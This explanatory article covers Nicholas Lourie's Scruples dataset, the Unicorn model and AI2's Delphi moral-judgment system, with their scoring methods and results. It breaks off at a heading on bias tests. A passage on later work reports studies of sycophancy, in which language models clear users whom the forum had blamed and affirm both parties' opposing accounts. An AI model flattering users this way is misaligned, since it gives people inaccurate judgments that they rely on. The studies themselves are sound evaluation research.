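# Nicholas Lourie and teaching machines descriptive moral judgment: Scruples and Delphi

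## Nicholas Lourie's research and the case for learning moral judgments from data

Nicholas Lourie is a machine learning researcher whose early work was on machine ethics, the effort to make machines understand or follow moral norms. At the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), he led Scruples, a project that trained language models to predict how members of an online forum would judge a real person's conduct. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) presented the data and models in *SCRUPLES*. He also led work on Unicorn, a model that answers questions that require common sense. AI2 later built Delphi from Unicorn. Delphi takes a short description of an act and returns a moral judgment such as "it's rude".

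Lourie did not co-write the original ten-author paper, *Delphi* by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), its 2022 revision, or the journal article that followed, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025). But the system was built with material he helped make. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Unicorn, which means that they trained it further on examples of a particular task, and some of those examples came from Scruples. Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi, who wrote the Scruples paper with Lourie, later worked on Delphi, as did Chandra Bhagavatula, a co-author on Unicorn. The arguments for Delphi should still be attributed to Jiang and colleagues, even where they resemble those in the Scruples paper.

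Before Scruples and Unicorn, which both came out in 2021, Lourie co-authored ATOMIC (2019), an "atlas" of everyday if-then knowledge for machines, according to ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Lourie, Nicholas*. At AI2 he worked on machine ethics, common sense, prompting and the evaluation of language models, according to Global AI Frontier Lab's *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), the notice for a talk he gave at New York University (NYU). He then applied deep learning to financial markets at Two Sigma, an investment firm, and went on to a PhD at NYU under He He and Kyunghyun Cho. By August 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) listed him at both NYU and FAIR, an AI research group at Meta. The paper gives no job title, but his contact address was still the university's, so he had apparently not left it.

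Lourie's doctoral work is mostly about how to tell whether a machine learning experiment has shown anything. A typical problem involves hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as how large a step the model takes at each update. One method may beat another simply because its inventors tried more settings. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2024) studied curves that plot a method's performance against the number of settings tried. They showed that the usual way of drawing these curves, with a single estimate and no margin of error, can give contradictory answers without warning.

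### Scaling laws

Large language models cost so much to train that developers try out ideas on small ones and extrapolate. The formulas they extrapolate with go by the name of scaling laws. These work well for pretraining loss, a model's error at predicting text during its initial training. What developers want in the end, though, is good performance on downstream tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tested how often the formulas carry over. In the best case they take a form like

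y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here y is the task score and x is the validation perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text its developers held back from training. Researchers fit the constants a, b and c using small models, then predict a larger model's score at a given perplexity.

Lourie and colleagues sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by how scores changed with scale. Only 18, or 39%, showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The choice of validation text could also change which training corpus looked better. On a question-answering task called CoQA, models trained on the RedPajama corpus looked better than models trained on the C4 corpus when the researchers measured perplexity on C4, but worse when they measured it on a collection of computer code.

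The 39% figure comes from one study's tasks, so it is a poor estimate for tasks in general. The authors also note that they reused data from two existing projects, which may share unnoticed biases, and that their conclusion covers current practice, which better techniques could improve.

Later papers have mostly accepted the finding and tried to work around it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites it for the view that no single formula fits every task. It instead trains a network to make the forecasts, which cut the average error on 66 tasks by 44% compared with the widely used logistic curves. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) has an easier goal, ranking models against each other. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often does follow a simple law in training compute,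 provided that the researchers control the conditions.

Lourie's 2026 follow-up, the paper with the Meta affiliation, studies scaling laws for pretraining loss, which other researchers had found unreliable in small models. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning. They could not identify a law when they tried 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each model size, but they found an accurate one with 256. This result does not change the 39% figure. They avoid that problem by comparing only models trained on the same data, where equal loss seems to bring equal ability, and they concede that small experiments still have limited power to predict the effect of changing the data.

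### Two distinctions

Scruples rests on a distinction from moral philosophy. Descriptive ethics studies what people judge right or wrong, while prescriptive ethics, also called normative ethics, studies how people ought to act. In one story from Scruples, a man shut his door on a salesperson with a quick "not interested", a friend called this rude, and the man asked an internet forum who was right. All seven people who voted blamed the salesperson. That result is a descriptive fact that anyone can check by counting the votes, but it doesn't settle the prescriptive question of whether the man acted well, since the friend could be right and all seven voters wrong.

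The other distinction is between top-down and bottom-up ways of giving a machine moral content. In a top-down approach, the designers write it in, for instance as logical rules or as constraints on what the system may do. In a bottom-up approach, the system learns it from examples or interaction, usually through supervised learning, where people supply the right answers, or reinforcement learning, where the system learns from rewards.

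Lourie and colleagues list these two distinctions separately, which seems right, because whether a system learns from examples or follows written rules doesn't determine what its output is for. A programmer could write out a village's table manners as a set of rules, which would be top-down and descriptive. If a hospital trained a model on its ethics committee's past rulings because it wanted the model to rule correctly, the approach would be bottom-up and prescriptive. Jiang and colleagues come close to treating the two distinctions as one. In the 2022 revision, they call Delphi's framework bottom-up, descriptive and example-based, and contrast it with work that is top-down, prescriptive and rule-based.

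The practical reason to learn moral judgments from examples is that short rules have too many exceptions. "Thou shalt not kill" sounds universal, as Jiang and colleagues observe, until the case is self-defence or a mosquito. Lying to spare a loved one's feelings pits a rule against lying against a rule against hurting people, and neither rule settles which takes precedence. The 2022 revision compares the situation to the history of AI, where attempts to write down intelligence as logical rules proved brittle and learning from large numbers of examples succeeded. It adds that people can follow abstract directives while AI "at least in its current form" cannot. That claim is now dated, because today's language models follow written instructions far better than those of 2022 did, so a designer can rely more on principles stated in plain words.

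Their other reason is moral. People have not agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who coded in a set of principles would be imposing their own, and Lourie and his coauthors think scientists alone should not do this. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a procedure for ethics that begins with cases. A philosopher gathers many people's judgments about many situations, looks for shared patterns, states them as principles and extends them to new situations. The procedure has some use whether or not objective moral truths exist, because it at least yields a consistent picture of what many people believe. On this view, machine learning makes it possible to carry out at scale what Rawls could offer only as a thought experiment.

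By 1971, Rawls held that ethical theory has to work in both directions, with general principles of justice also guiding judgments about cases. Jiang and colleagues agree, because a model that generalizes from a crowd's judgments will pick up whatever prejudices the crowd shares. This removes some of the moral advantage they claim for the bottom-up approach. Someone must choose the principles used to correct the crowd, and even a model trained without them depends on someone's choice of whose judgments to collect.

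### The Scruples authors' argument

Lourie and colleagues wrote before Delphi existed and claimed less. They begin with the observation that models by then matched or beat people on several major tests of language understanding, but that readers infer much that a text does not state. Someone who reads about a man closing a door in a salesperson's face infers that nobody had invited the salesperson, and understands why the man might wonder whether he was rude. A system without a grasp of social norms misses this.

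The authors then turn from reading to conduct. Software increasingly deals with people directly, and they cite earlier trouble with chatbots as evidence that a system without knowledge of moral norms can produce biased and unjust output. A system that works among people therefore has to predict what they will find acceptable.

The paper then separates two problems: "people must determine what norms to build into systems", and systems need to be able to predict and understand the norms of the communities in which they operate. The authors address only the second and leave the first to people in general. They say little about why the second can be pursued on its own, beyond citing an earlier comparison by Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013), who argued that descriptive approaches may have more immediate practical value. One possible reason, which the authors don't give, is that researchers can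 check predictions of a forum's judgments against its members' votes, and so measure progress while philosophers still disagree about ethics.

The descriptive aim also changes what counts as a correct answer. People often disagree about real-life conduct. Someone who wants to know how one ought to act will treat that disagreement as an obstacle, but it is part of any description of what people think. The authors therefore had their models predict the label distribution, the share of people who gave each possible judgment of a case. A model that returned only the majority view would misdescribe an evenly divided community.

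Lourie and colleagues had little earlier work to build on. Some researchers had trained models to spot the themes of one psychological theory of morality in social media posts. Others had collected 1,387 right and wrong responses to situations from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one. Lourie's team added a real community's reactions to things its members had done or were thinking of doing.

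### Prediction and action

In principle, predicting moral judgments can be kept separate from deciding what is right. A model may accurately predict that most members of a forum will condemn an act, but this doesn't establish whether the act is wrong. Some uses preserve this distinction. If an email program warns a user that the recipient will probably find a message rude, the user learns something about the recipient and still decides whether to send it.

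Now suppose the program blocks the message. The forecast is the same, but somebody has decided that likely disapproval is a good enough reason to stop people from writing to each other. That decision is prescriptive, and it doesn't follow from the forecast, however accurate the forecast is.

The problem is clearer when people disagree. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 55% of a community would blame a person for some act and 45% would not. A system that has to act could side with the majority, hold back whenever a large minority objects, or ask its user, and the prediction does not determine which it should do. Siding with the majority is as much a moral rule as the other options, and a contentious one wherever the majority is prejudiced. Lourie and colleagues predict the whole distribution, which shows disagreement that a single verdict would hide. They do not provide a rule for acting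 on that disagreement, and the way they divided the problem did not require one.

Researchers also choose, at an earlier stage, whose judgments to collect. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi with standard morality questionnaires and found that, despite some inconsistencies, Delphi's answers tended to match the moral principles associated with the demographic groups of the people who had labelled its training data. For a descriptive project this is somewhat encouraging, because it means the model learned roughly what its labellers believed. But users from other groups get the labellers' morality too, and they had no say in who the labellers were. Jiang and colleagues note that their data mainly reflect English-speaking cultures of the United States in this century.

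The descriptive project still has value. A system that acts among people will embody some moral choices whatever its designers do, and if it can't predict how people will react, it makes those choices without knowing how they will be received. Even a designer who intends to overrule a community on some point benefits from knowing what the community thinks. The Scruples paper shows that predicting norms is useful, and perhaps necessary, but it doesn't show or claim that prediction is enough. Its division holds up as long as somebody else supplies the rule for using the predictions. It fails when a developer releases the predictor by itself and users treat its output as a ruling, which is roughly what critics later said had happened with Delphi.

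Lourie and his co-authors anticipate part of the difficulty in the paper's ethics statement. They warn that "one community's norms may be inappropriate when applied to another", urge anyone who might deploy such a system to consider the norms of users' communities and the likely consequences, and say that the code, models and data should not be put into use without careful evaluation. This is sound advice, but the Scruples models do not build it in. They take in a story and predict how one forum would vote on it. They have no input for where a user lives or what that user's neighbours believe, so whoever deploys such a model has to find out whether the forum's norms fit.

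## Scruples: predicting how a community judges real-life conduct

The votes in Scruples come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users reply, usually including one of five abbreviations in their comment. YTA ("you're the asshole") blames the writer, NTA ("not the asshole") blames the other party, ESH blames everyone, NAH blames no one, and INFO asks for more detail. Lourie and colleagues wanted real stories because they expected fiction and published non-fiction to misrepresent the situations people face. They also avoided stories written by paid crowd workers, because these often contain quirks of wording that reveal the answer.

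### The Anecdotes and the Dilemmas

The team collected posts from November 2018 to April 2019 and turned them into the Anecdotes, 32,766 stories with 626,714 judgments. They used automatic rules to remove deleted and other unusable posts, then to extract a label from each comment. They counted only direct replies to the post, which excluded side arguments between commenters. Writers can edit their posts after replies come in, which could reveal the verdict in the story, so the researchers used the original text, which a forum bot saves in the comments. They checked 625 posts and 625 comments by hand and found that the rules had sorted 99% of the posts and 95% of the comments correctly.

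The record for the salesperson story, for example, has a title, the man's account, a note that the event really happened, and a tally with all seven votes under "other". The paper takes "other" to mean the salesperson, but the label is vaguer, because the man was also at odds with his friend, and a voter who typed NTA may have meant only that the man had done nothing wrong.

A vote that someone was in the wrong doesn't show how wrong they were. Forgetting to say thank you and hurting somebody could both get unanimous YTA votes. The Dilemmas address this by comparing actions. The researchers extracted a short phrase describing the action from each story's title, paired the phrases at random, and asked five crowd workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one of the 10,000 pairs, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library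 than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Random pairing makes some comparisons strange, and the researchers concede that often neither action is clearly worse.

### Scoring a prediction when people disagree

In another story, the writer had kept quiet about a friend who was cheating on his wife. Seven voters blamed the writer and eight did not, a split that a majority verdict would hide. To score predictions of the label distribution, Lourie and colleagues mainly used cross-entropy. For one story, this is

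−Σ_j s_j · ln(p_j)

where s_j is the share of votes that went to label j and p_j is the probability the model gave that label.

Suppose that 60% of people condemn an act and 40% don't. A perfect predictor assigns those same probabilities and scores −(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4), or about 0.67. No predictor can score lower, because people really do disagree about the act. A predictor that puts 99% on condemnation gets the majority view right but scores about 1.85, because it assigns only 1% to the view that 40% of people hold.

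So a model can't reach a score of zero, and it isn't obvious what a good score would be. Researchers usually compare models with people, but people find it hard to state a whole distribution of opinion, and hiring a large crowd for every story costs too much. Scruples instead introduces BEST, an estimate of the score that a perfect predictor would get. This predictor would know how likely a random member of the community is to choose each label, but not which labels the actual voters chose.

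The estimate relies on a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different splits of opinion are. It has one parameter per label, which acts like a number of imaginary votes cast before the real ones. The researchers first find the parameters that best fit the vote counts across all the stories. For each story, they add the real votes to these parameters, which gives a range of plausible true splits. They draw one split at random, score it as if it were a prediction, repeat this thousands of times and average the scores.

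A simplified case with two labels shows why this is better than taking the votes at face value. If the parameters start at (1, 1) and all seven voters choose the same label, the parameters become (8, 1). That label's true share is then about 89% on average, and the perfect predictor's expected score is 0.125. Taking the votes at face value would give 100% and zero, which ignores the possibility that an eighth voter might have disagreed.

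In simulations where the researchers knew the right answer, BEST missed the true cross-entropy by 0.1% with data like the Anecdotes, and by 1.1% with only three votes per example. The simulated votes were independent, but forum users can read other comments before they post their own. For *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), Chen, Shin and colleagues had 2,159 people judge dilemmas from the same forum twice. Those who saw how the forum had split changed their verdict or lost confidence 15.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% for those who saw no votes. If early comments sway later ones in the same way, some of the one-sidedness in a story's votes depends on who happened to comment first. No model could predict that from the text, so BEST probably sets a somewhat harder target than any model could reach.

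### Divided people and unsure models

Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw scores z into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

A softmax output of 0.5 for each of two labels can represent a confident prediction that people will split evenly, or a prediction that nearly everyone will choose the same label, with complete uncertainty about which one. Anyone using the prediction would want to know which case applies, but the output doesn't distinguish them.

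Lourie and colleagues replaced the softmax layer with a Dirichlet-multinomial one. The network now outputs a positive number for each label, α_j = exp(z_j), and uses these numbers as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over possible splits. The average prediction for each label is α_j divided by the sum of the α's, which is the same as the softmax formula. The size of the sum also shows how sure the model is.

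Parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both average 0.5. With (1, 1), every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely. With (50, 50), the share almost certainly lies between 35% and 65%. If five people then vote, the model with (1, 1) gives a 17% chance to a 5–0 result for the first label and the same chance to a 3–2 result. The model with (50, 50) gives them 3% and 31%. Training can therefore reward a model for being confident about a split where people do split, and penalize it where they turn out to agree. For story i, with N_i votes in total, Y_ij of them for label j, and A_i as the sum of the α's, the loss is

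L = −Σ_i [ ln Γ(A_i) − ln Γ(N_i + A_i) + Σ_j ( ln Γ(Y_ij + α_ij) − ln Γ(α_ij) ) ]

leaving out terms that don't depend on the model. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

### Results

The best system was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned with the new layer. These are its scores on stories and pairs held out from training. Macro F1 compares the model's top prediction with the majority label and weights rare and common labels equally. Higher scores are better.

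| | Anecdotes | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy: equal chance for every label | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| Cross-entropy: best model | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| Cross-entropy: BEST | 0.742 | 0.498 |
| Macro F1: best model | 0.302 | 0.783 |
| Macro F1: people | 0.490 | 0.804 |

The paper's simplest baselines on the Anecdotes, which all scored 1.609, are a weak comparison and make RoBERTa's 1.030 look like a big improvement. In the development set, which the researchers used for tuning, 54% of votes blamed the other party, 30% the author, 9% nobody and 5% everybody, while 2% asked for more information. A predictor that ignored the story and always gave those figures would score about 1.13, assuming that the average story's votes split roughly the way all votes do. Measured from 1.13, RoBERTa covered only about a quarter of the distance to BEST. On the Dilemmas, where ignoring the text gives 0.693,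 it covered about two thirds.

The Dirichlet layer in the winning system seems to have improved scores only because it uses every vote. In a comparison on the development sets, RoBERTa scored 1.043 on the Anecdotes when trained on majority verdicts, and 1.027 with either the Dirichlet layer or an ordinary softmax trained on each story's averaged votes. On the Dilemmas, both of these methods scored 0.570, against 0.578 for majority verdicts. The layer does add an estimate of its own certainty. Scruples illustrates this with single examples but doesn't test whether the model is wrong more often when it is less certain.

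### Was the story the hard part?

Lourie and colleagues infer from the gap between the two halves of Scruples that models struggled more with "complex narratives" than with basic moral judgment. This is plausible, since a story contains several people, actions and excuses, while a Dilemma contains two short phrases. But RoBERTa could also take in at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the average story ran to about 410 by the paper's count, so the model can't have processed the longer stories in full.

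But the two tasks differ in more than narrative. The Dilemmas have two answers, both common, while the Anecdotes have five, three of them rare, which lowers macro F1 for any model that seldom predicts the rare ones. The researchers also screened the crowd workers who voted on the Dilemmas, partly for agreement with each other. Some Dilemmas can be answered from single words. Actions built on "ruining" were the worse choice in 92 of 110 cases, and those built on "lying" in 132 of 180. A simple model that only counted words reached a macro F1 of 0.643 on the Dilemmas, well above the score of about 0.5 from guessing but well below RoBERTa's. A good score on the Dilemmas may therefore come from learning which words sound bad as much as from grasping "basic ethical judgments". A cleaner test would keep the voters and labels fixed and vary only the amount of story.

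### What the votes represent

The tally on any one story is a rough guide to what the forum thinks, because the median story has only eight votes. If a community were evenly divided, eight random members would still split 6–2 or more lopsidedly 29% of the time. BEST allows for this sampling error when it sets the target, and training on thousands of stories averages some of it out.

The voters are also self-selected. They enjoy judging strangers and took the time to write a comment, and Scruples leaves out the many readers who only upvote. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026), which used later posts from the same forum, warns that the forum's users are comfortable disclosing their lives online and that its norms are probably Western and Anglo-American. These biases don't make Scruples inaccurate as a description of one forum.

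A more serious problem is that every story comes from one party to the dispute, who chooses the facts and has an interest in looking good. This may partly explain why so many votes clear the author. A model trained on these votes learns how people react to one side's account, and they might have voted differently on a neutral witness's report of the same events.

### Later models on the same forum

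Lourie and colleagues blamed the difficulty of understanding narrative. Large language models can now easily follow a long story about a family quarrel, but they still often disagree with the forum's verdicts, which suggests that narrative was not the main difficulty. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave 10,826 posts to seven models from 2024 or earlier. They took the top-rated comment as the forum's verdict and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 came closest, at only 0.34. The models were fairly consistent with themselves but not with each other. Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79% of cases and Claude Haiku in 8%, compared with 17% for the forum. The models did better when pooled, since the more of them chose NTA or YTA, the larger the share of commenters who had chosen the same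 verdict.

More recent work has looked at sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, took 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, and found that 11 models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average. An earlier test of eight models, *ELEPHANT* (2025), found an average of 42%, with a range from 18% to 65%. Because the forum had blamed all these writers, the posts can only reveal errors of leniency, and they can't distinguish a model that flatters the user from one that is lenient to everyone. Telling the same conflict from each side gives better evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, cite an experiment that did this, in which models affirmed both parties' opposing accounts in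 nearly half of cases. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares answers from the chat window with answers from the interface that software developers use, and reports a difference.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment suggests that a model's verdict depends partly on how the researcher asks for it. They used 2,939 posts from early 2025 and four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share as changed when the models were asked the same question twice. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%, and asking for the explanation before the verdict, with the story unchanged, changed 22.8%. In a sample balanced across verdicts, the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9% when the models received only the story, with no request for a verdict. Narrators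 who added a line of self-justification got slightly more blame, although sycophantic models would be expected to blame them less.

The gender of the people involved also affects models' verdicts. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, rewrote 11,270 posts so that only the parties' genders changed. Most verdicts stayed the same, but changing the other party from a man to a woman multiplied the odds that a model would blame the writer by between 2.7 and 9.2, depending on the model. This is a defect in a model meant to give fair rulings, but it might not be in one meant to predict the forum's verdicts, because the forum may have the same bias. The experiment compared models only with themselves, so it can't show whether the forum does.

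Russo and colleagues come closest to the original Scruples question of whether a model can predict both the majority verdict and how opinion splits. They selected 1,618 dilemmas from late 2024, rewrote them to remove the forum's style, and asked each model for a verdict as many times as there were human comments. They then compared the share of "acceptable" answers from models and humans. GPT models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel that mixed several companies' models was off by 22. The models did well where people agreed. Where people were close to evenly split, the GPT models missed by about 34 points because they kept giving the same answer.

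This counts against the idea that reading comprehension was the main barrier, at least for divisive stories. Information about people did help. Russo and colleagues sampled sets of values that commenters tend to cite on a given topic, such as honesty or child welfare, and told the model to judge by a different set each time. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. The models they tested are now well behind the best. They also only counted up the models' verdicts, whereas Lourie's team trained its models to forecast the vote. A model that always sides with the majority when asked for its own verdict might still predict, if asked, that 40% of readers would disagree.

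## Delphi: a moral judgment model trained from Unicorn

Many moral judgments depend on facts about the world. Jiang and colleagues give the example, in their 2025 article, of asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. Whether that is all right depends on what a live wire does. They therefore built Delphi on Unicorn, a model that could already answer some questions about how the world works.

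### Unicorn

In *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021), Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues grouped six multiple-choice datasets under the name Rainbow. αNLI involves choosing the best explanation of how a story got from its beginning to its end, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage. CosmosQA contains questions about everyday narratives, PIQA about physical know-how, and SocialIQA about social situations. WinoGrande involves working out what an ambiguous word refers to.

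A new dataset can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the team wanted to know whether training on some of these tasks would reduce the number of examples a model needs for another. They compared three methods. Multitask training mixes all the datasets, including the target. Sequential training uses the other datasets first and then the target alone. The third method trains on the full mix and then on the target alone. Sequential training almost always matched or beat the others, and it rarely hurt performance. On WinoGrande, a mid-sized version of Google's T5 language model scored 77.0% when trained on that task alone, 72.1% with multitask training and 78.7% with sequential training.

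It is hard to say what a gain of 1.7 points is worth. Lourie and his co-authors therefore introduced the cost equivalent curve, which expresses a gain as a saving in training examples:

g(n) = f_new⁻¹( f_old(n) )

Here f_old(n) and f_new(n) are the accuracies the old and new methods reach with n examples, and g(n) is the number of examples the new method needs to match the old method's accuracy with n. The paper's main illustration uses CommonsenseQA, a dataset outside Rainbow, as the target. A model trained on CommonsenseQA alone needed about 10,000 examples to reach the accuracy that a model trained with Rainbow mixed in reached with about 5,000. Mixing in GLUE, a collection of general language tests, raised the number needed above 10,000. The method assumes that accuracy always rises with more data, since otherwise f_new has no inverse.

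Larger models saved more examples than smaller ones. Knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked entries, gave almost no benefit, including ATOMIC, which Lourie had helped to build. The authors point out that T5's original training had already included GLUE, which weakens the comparison between GLUE and Rainbow. Rainbow may have helped because it was new to the model rather than because its content suits common sense better.

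Unicorn is the largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, trained on all six datasets at once. After further training on individual tasks, it set records on eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag (93.9%) and SocialIQA (83.2%). Those scores are now only of historical interest. Lourie and colleagues meant Unicorn as a starting point for others to fine-tune.

### The Commonsense Norm Bank

To fine-tune Unicorn into Delphi, Jiang and colleagues compiled the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has 1,670,620 examples from five existing datasets. About 87% come from Social Chemistry, which pairs one-sentence situations from sources including r/AmItheAsshole and the advice column *Dear Abby* with rules of thumb written by crowd workers, such as that running a blender at 5am is rude. Moral Stories added 144,000 examples built from short stories in which a character pursues a goal through a moral or an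 immoral act. The Social Bias Inference Corpus supplied about 28,000 examples about social media posts, with the offensive ones marked as bad things to say. ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, supplied about 21,000 short scenarios. The remaining 28,296 examples came from Scruples.

Some of the situations in these examples came from Reddit, although GeekWire, a technology news site, later described that idea as a misunderstanding. The judgments on the situations came from crowd workers, not from Reddit.

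The figure of 1.7 million also overstates how many judgments people made. Social Chemistry has only 292,000 rules of thumb. The team used templates to turn each one into several examples: a statement, a question, and versions of both with the background situation attached. They also varied the grammar, such as changing "eating pizza" to "ate pizza", to make the model less sensitive to wording.

Scruples treated disagreement as part of what a model should predict, but the Norm Bank mostly leaves it out. ETHICS deliberately avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment, and Delphi learned only which action to prefer in each Scruples pair, not how the five votes had split. Delphi therefore can't report how divided people are. Jiang and colleagues list as an open question whether a system could learn to produce "distributional moral opinions".

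### Three kinds of question

The 2021 version of Delphi handled three kinds of question. In the free-form mode, a user describes an act or asks about it, and the model classifies it as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and writes a short judgment. In the yes/no mode, the user enters a moral claim, and the model agrees or disagrees. The team trained this mode on Social Chemistry's rules, both as written and reversed. For example, the model learned to agree that it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to go on, and to answer "No, it's ok" to the claim that it's wrong. In the relative mode, the user enters two actions, and the model picks the more acceptable one.

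T5's input and output are both text, so one network could learn all three modes together. Training took about 72 hours on Google's specialised chips and went through the data roughly four times. Since Unicorn had already been trained on Rainbow, Delphi's training in effect followed Lourie's sequential method, with moral judgment as the final task.

Delphi used the Scruples Dilemmas only in its relative mode and did not use the Anecdotes directly. Jiang and colleagues reversed the Dilemmas' labels because the original workers had picked the less ethical action. The 2022 revision moved the relative mode to an appendix on the grounds that comparing actions was not Delphi's intended use, but the pairs stayed in the training data.

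Delphi chose correctly in 77.8% of the pairs, close to the much smaller RoBERTa's score on the Dilemmas and slightly below people's. The test items differ somewhat, and the Scruples scores were macro F1 rather than accuracy, but the two measures should be close when the two answers are roughly equally common. So Delphi seems to have done no better than RoBERTa on Lourie's task, despite being far larger and having far more moral training data, probably because there was little room left to improve.

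### Killing a bear

Delphi could change its answer when the circumstances changed. It answered "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" again for killing one to please a child, so it was not reacting only to the word "killing". It also judged that throwing a ball was okay, throwing a metal ball was dangerous and throwing a meatball was rude.

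To test this more systematically, the team wrote 259 situations, starting from simple acts and adding or changing details. Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly. Jiang and colleagues report a lead of 16.1 points over GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but that figure is for GPT-3 with 30 worked examples in its prompt. GPT-3 scored higher with three examples, at 75.4%, which reduces Delphi's lead to 13.3 points.

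Delphi often changed its verdict over details that don't matter. It judged killing a cute bear the same as killing a bear, but judged killing an ugly bear differently. It called practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It called genocide wrong, but "okay" if it created jobs, perhaps because creating jobs usually appears in descriptions of good acts. Jiang and colleagues report all these failures and note that nothing in such a system enforces consistency.

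### What 92.8% measures

Delphi was right on 92.8% of held-out Norm Bank items, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. The table gives the underlying scores in percent. The first three columns score the model's chosen class against the Norm Bank's label. The last column shows how often crowd workers found the model's written answer plausible, averaged over the free-form and yes/no modes.

| | Free-form, three classes | Free-form, bad or not | Yes/no | Rated plausible |
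|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4 | 93.5 | 98.0 | 92.8 |
| Delphi trained without Unicorn | 80.4 | 93.3 | 98.0 | – |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 49.9 | 68.9 | 82.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 41.7 | 52.3 | 68.1 | – |
| Always the commonest label | 40.6 | 66.1 | 50.0 | – |

Delphi's 92.8% score is the average of two plausibility ratings, for which three workers judged each answer and the majority decided. The 2025 article incorrectly describes it as the rate at which Delphi's predictions matched crowd workers' labels. Matching a label is a harder test, because several answers to the same question can be plausible. When Delphi had to separate good acts from discretionary ones, its accuracy was 80.4%.

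GPT-3's 60.2%, by contrast, is the average of two label-matching scores, 52.3% and 68.1%. The first is lower than a program would get by always giving the most common label, which suggests that the researchers' prompting method understated GPT-3's ability. They had attached phrases such as "this action is good" to each act and chosen the version to which the model assigned the highest probability. With 30 examples in the prompt, crowd workers accepted 82.8% of GPT-3's answers. Delphi's lead was therefore 10 points rather than 33 when crowd workers judged both models' answers.

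Unlike GPT-3, Delphi had also trained on more than a million items in the same style. Some of its lead must therefore come from training on Norm Bank's conventions, such as classing eating apples as discretionary rather than good. The 2025 article's newer comparisons fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples, below the older GPT-3 with 30 examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully equip a model to predict people's moral judgments. That may have been true of those models, but they are all several generations old now, and the result can't be applied to current ones.

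Delphi did worse on questions that people made up for it. For the 2021 paper, the team collected 2,160 deliberately tricky questions from crowd workers and from early logs of their online demo. Crowd workers accepted 80.6% of Delphi's answers to these and 75.8% of GPT-3's. The first figure is probably the source of GeekWire's "little over 80%" for Delphi's performance "in the wild". If so, it predates the public launch, and the public's questions may have been harder still.

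### What Unicorn contributed

As the table shows, Unicorn made almost no difference to Delphi's accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues started from plain T5 instead, the largest drop in accuracy was 1.6 points, on the Scruples pairs. They describe Unicorn's contribution as minor.

This may be because the Norm Bank has plenty of examples. Lourie and his co-authors had found in their own experiments that multitask training on other datasets helps most when examples of the target task are scarce. In a later test, 0.1% of the Norm Bank's training data, or about 1,400 examples, was enough for 86.9% accuracy. Unicorn helped most on the Scruples pairs, the mode with the fewest examples.

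Tests with very little data support this explanation. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned plain T5, Unicorn and Delphi on 100 examples from each of the five parts of ETHICS. Unicorn beat T5 on four of the five parts, scoring 47.6% against 33.9% on justice, for example, but lost narrowly on utilitarianism. Delphi beat both on all five. Common sense learned from Rainbow does seem to help a model learn moral judgments from a few examples, but that advantage nearly disappeared with over a million examples.

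The kind of example mattered as well as the number. In another test, the team trained one model only on simple acts, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The model trained on the mixture reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the other, even though its training set was about one-seventh the size.

### Tests for bias

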